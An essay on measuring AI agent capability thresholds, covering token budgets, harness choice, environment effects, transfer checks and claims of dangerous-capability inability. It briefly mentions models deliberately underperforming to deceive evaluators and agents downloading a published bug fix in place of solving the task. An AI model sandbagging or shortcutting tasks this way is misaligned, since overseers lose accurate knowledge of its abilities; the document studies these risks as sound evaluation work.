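A threshold can change with the number of tokens an agent is allowed to use per task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives 80% time horizons for hacking tasks at two token limits. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

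Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts them off first, and a threshold in task length partly reflects that budget. Changing the harness can shift the threshold just as changing the budget can, since Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for one model.

Extra compute doesn't help on every task. AISI found that every model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, levelled off within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget brought one model a negligible gain on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. However, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that scores can also stop rising because of a cap on turns, a time-out or poor handling of a long history,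 rather than the model's own limit.

### The same factors in another environment

The UniACE study also separated the effect of its framework from the effect of the environment on tasks that require web research. Its researchers ran the shared harness once with the live web and once with saved pages:

| Tasks and model | Published score | Shared harness, live web | Shared harness, saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
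| Web search, Qwen3-30B | 22.5% | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Research, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| Research, GPT-4o mini | 84.1% | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Switching to the new framework changed scores by −54.5 to +12 points, and replacing live web pages with saved ones then raised them by 7 to 38 points. The two models in the research tasks scored within 5 points of each other on the live web but 35 points apart with saved pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked the agent. The saved collection also came from the benchmarks' own reference sources, which left less irrelevant material to search, so the gains don't measure only the harm from broken pages.

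Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, deliberately changed the environment and kept the agent the same. They studied failures in five kinds of work, including airline bookings and medical records, and modified the tools' responses. For example, the command for changing directory now confirmed the new location, and a product search also returned the products sorted by price. Averaged over three models, the success rate rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the kind of work. The gain was 11.8 points on the tasks whose failures they had studied and 7.0 points on unseen tasks.

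An evaluator who recorded only the task and its length would have seen no change in the factors. Some of the modifications also did part of the agent's work, such as sorting or checking rules, so a higher threshold in the new environment would not mean the agent had improved at those operations.

Access to information can matter as much as the design of the tools. When Liu and Han initially allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models spent 71% of their attempts downloading the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the web. A threshold measured with web access would have described the agent's ability to find answers online.

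### One standard harness or the best one for each model

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) argues that evaluators should compare models in one standard harness. The standard would fix the general prompt, the agent's memory format and the handling of tool calls, while each benchmark kept its own tasks and tools. Without a standard, one harness may reject a tool call over a misplaced comma while another repairs it, and a comparison across the two would count this difference between harnesses as a difference between models. The paper also proposes numbering each version of the standard and avoiding comparisons of scores across versions.

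They reject commercial products such as Claude Code as the standard because a company designs its harness around its own model. But a neutral design can also suit some models better than others. In UniACE, a neutral standard harness by several of the same researchers, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above GPT-4o. That result applies to this harness and would be a poor guide to what GPT-4o could do in a more suitable one.

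The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, takes a more flexible position in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends always grading outputs in the same way, but letting prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. The guidance formally excludes agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

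The choice therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Harness to use |
|---|---|
| Which model does better under the same conditions? | one fixed harness, preferably repeated with others |
| Under which conditions will this product fail? | the product's own |
| What could this model do with good support? | the best one found for each model |

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why the first question needs more than one harness. They measured how reliably 22 benchmarks rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Write V for the variance between models and W for the variance due to some harnesses suiting some models better. With h harnesses and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the model ranking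 is

V / (V + W/h).

If V and W are equal, reliability is at most 0.5 with one harness and 0.75 with three, however many tasks the evaluator runs. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Many of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, so the individual estimates are rough.

Picking the harness with the highest score tends to overstate how well it works. Suppose four harnesses all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on a separate set of 100 tasks. The best of the four will score about 55% on average, through luck alone. The evaluator should therefore choose the harness on one set of tasks and report its results on another. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, plus a handful for early exploration.

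### A procedure for checking transfer

An evaluator can test how far a fitted boundary applies by predicting success in progressively less familiar conditions:

1. **Held-out cells.** The evaluator runs new tasks at settings that played no part in the fit. Tasks from the same template should stay on one side of the split, as they do when *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests its choice of harness.
2. **A second environment.** The evaluator builds the same factors into different work, such as managing a calendar instead of a database.
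3. **Realistic tasks.** The evaluator can't set the factors here, but can measure them, for example by counting the steps in a reference solution and the available tools that it doesn't use.

The evaluator writes down the predictions before each stage and reports their *calibration*, which is how closely predicted success rates match observed ones. Here are hypothetical results for the agent whose surface was fitted earlier, with 100 episodes per cell:

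| Steps and irrelevant tools | Predicted | Held-out cells | Second environment | Realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 steps, 5 tools | 88% | 87% | 80% | 62% |
| 28 steps, 5 tools | 63% | 65% | 47% | 58% |
| 14 steps, 15 tools | 74% | 71% | 60% | 41% |
| 28 steps, 15 tools | 19% | 21% | 11% | 47% |
| Brier score | | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

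The predictions for the held-out cells are within 3 points of the observed rates, which is less than the standard error of most of those rates. In the second environment, the log-odds of success are lower by about 0.63 in every cell, so the effects of length and tools have transferred and only the overall difficulty has changed. A few episodes are enough to correct for that change. With 10 irrelevant tools, the correction moves the 50% threshold from 24 steps to 19.

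On realistic tasks, the average success rate is 52%, not far from the predicted 61%, but the predictions for individual cells are less accurate than guessing 50% for every cell. The two factors no longer separate successes from failures well, so the evaluator should not report a threshold for realistic tasks and should look for another feature that explains the failures.

### Inside and outside the tested range

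The held-out cells above lie between tested levels. If longer tasks never help the agent, its success rate at 28 steps must lie between its rates at 20 and 40, whatever formula the evaluator fits. At 80 steps, the same assumption gives only an upper limit, which is the rate at 40 steps. The agent could do almost that well or fail every time, so the evaluator's prediction depends entirely on the fitted formula.

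AISI had this problem with its hacking tasks, the longest of which takes people 12 hours. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so it couldn't tell how sharply their reliability would fall on longer ones.

Interpolation can still be badly wrong if the success rate drops abruptly between two tested settings. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at 20 steps and 20% at 40. A straight line in log-odds against the log of the step count predicts about 60% at 28 steps, but if the drop is abrupt, the true rate there is either 90% or 20%. Only episodes run between 20 and 40 steps can show which prediction is right.

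The threshold may also fail to hold for a setup that is within the tested range of every factor. If an evaluator tested long tasks only with few tools and short tasks only with many, a long task with many tools would be within both ranges but far from every tested combination.

### From failure to inability

A developer can't show that a model is not dangerous just by finding that the agent fails beyond 24 steps in one configuration. The developer would need to show that the agent fails with every prompt, harness, tool and budget that anyone could give the model, including those that nobody has tried.

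Whether a model succeeds at a task can depend on the setup. When Song and colleagues took operations that an agent had got wrong, such as averaging a list of times, and posed them without the surrounding material, the model could do them consistently. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

The required success probability matters too. A 50% threshold may suit a company that needs reliable work, but an attacker who can retry needs only one success. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

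A claim of inability therefore needs a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call *elicitation*. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires this of the companies that sign it. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories' elicitation methods must be at least state of the art and match what potential misusers could do. Such methods include fine-tuning the model and changing its compute budget, harness, tools and prompts. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the evaluator, since a model that deliberately underperforms would appear to have a lower threshold.

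AISI treats a score that is still rising at the largest compute budget as a lower bound. It is developing "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. An evaluator can test a boundary the same way, by repeating the cells just beyond it with larger budgets. If the boundary keeps moving, the experiment has not found the model's limit.

The claim also needs a safety margin, whose direction depends on the decision. A company that wants reliable work should allow only tasks somewhat easier than the threshold. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should assume that the model can do tasks somewhat harder than the ones it failed. The confidence interval is too narrow to serve as this margin because it covers only chance variation in one setup. For the agent with 10 irrelevant tools, the interval ran from 21.5 to 26.3 steps,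 while a larger budget multiplied AISI's time horizons by six or seven. A better margin would also cover the largest shift seen across the harnesses, budgets and environments tested, and leave room for possible improvements after the evaluation.

Finally, the result can't be assumed to hold after the system changes. O'Brien advises testers to repeat an experiment after an update. That would be expensive for every small release, since popular coding harnesses have more than two a day, according to Liu and Han. For routine updates, an evaluator could rerun a few cells on each side of the boundary and repeat the full experiment if their results change. With a new model or a much larger budget, the evaluator should search for the boundary again, including in cells that the old agent always failed. The new experiment should also include some cells that the old agent passed, because AISI found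 that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.
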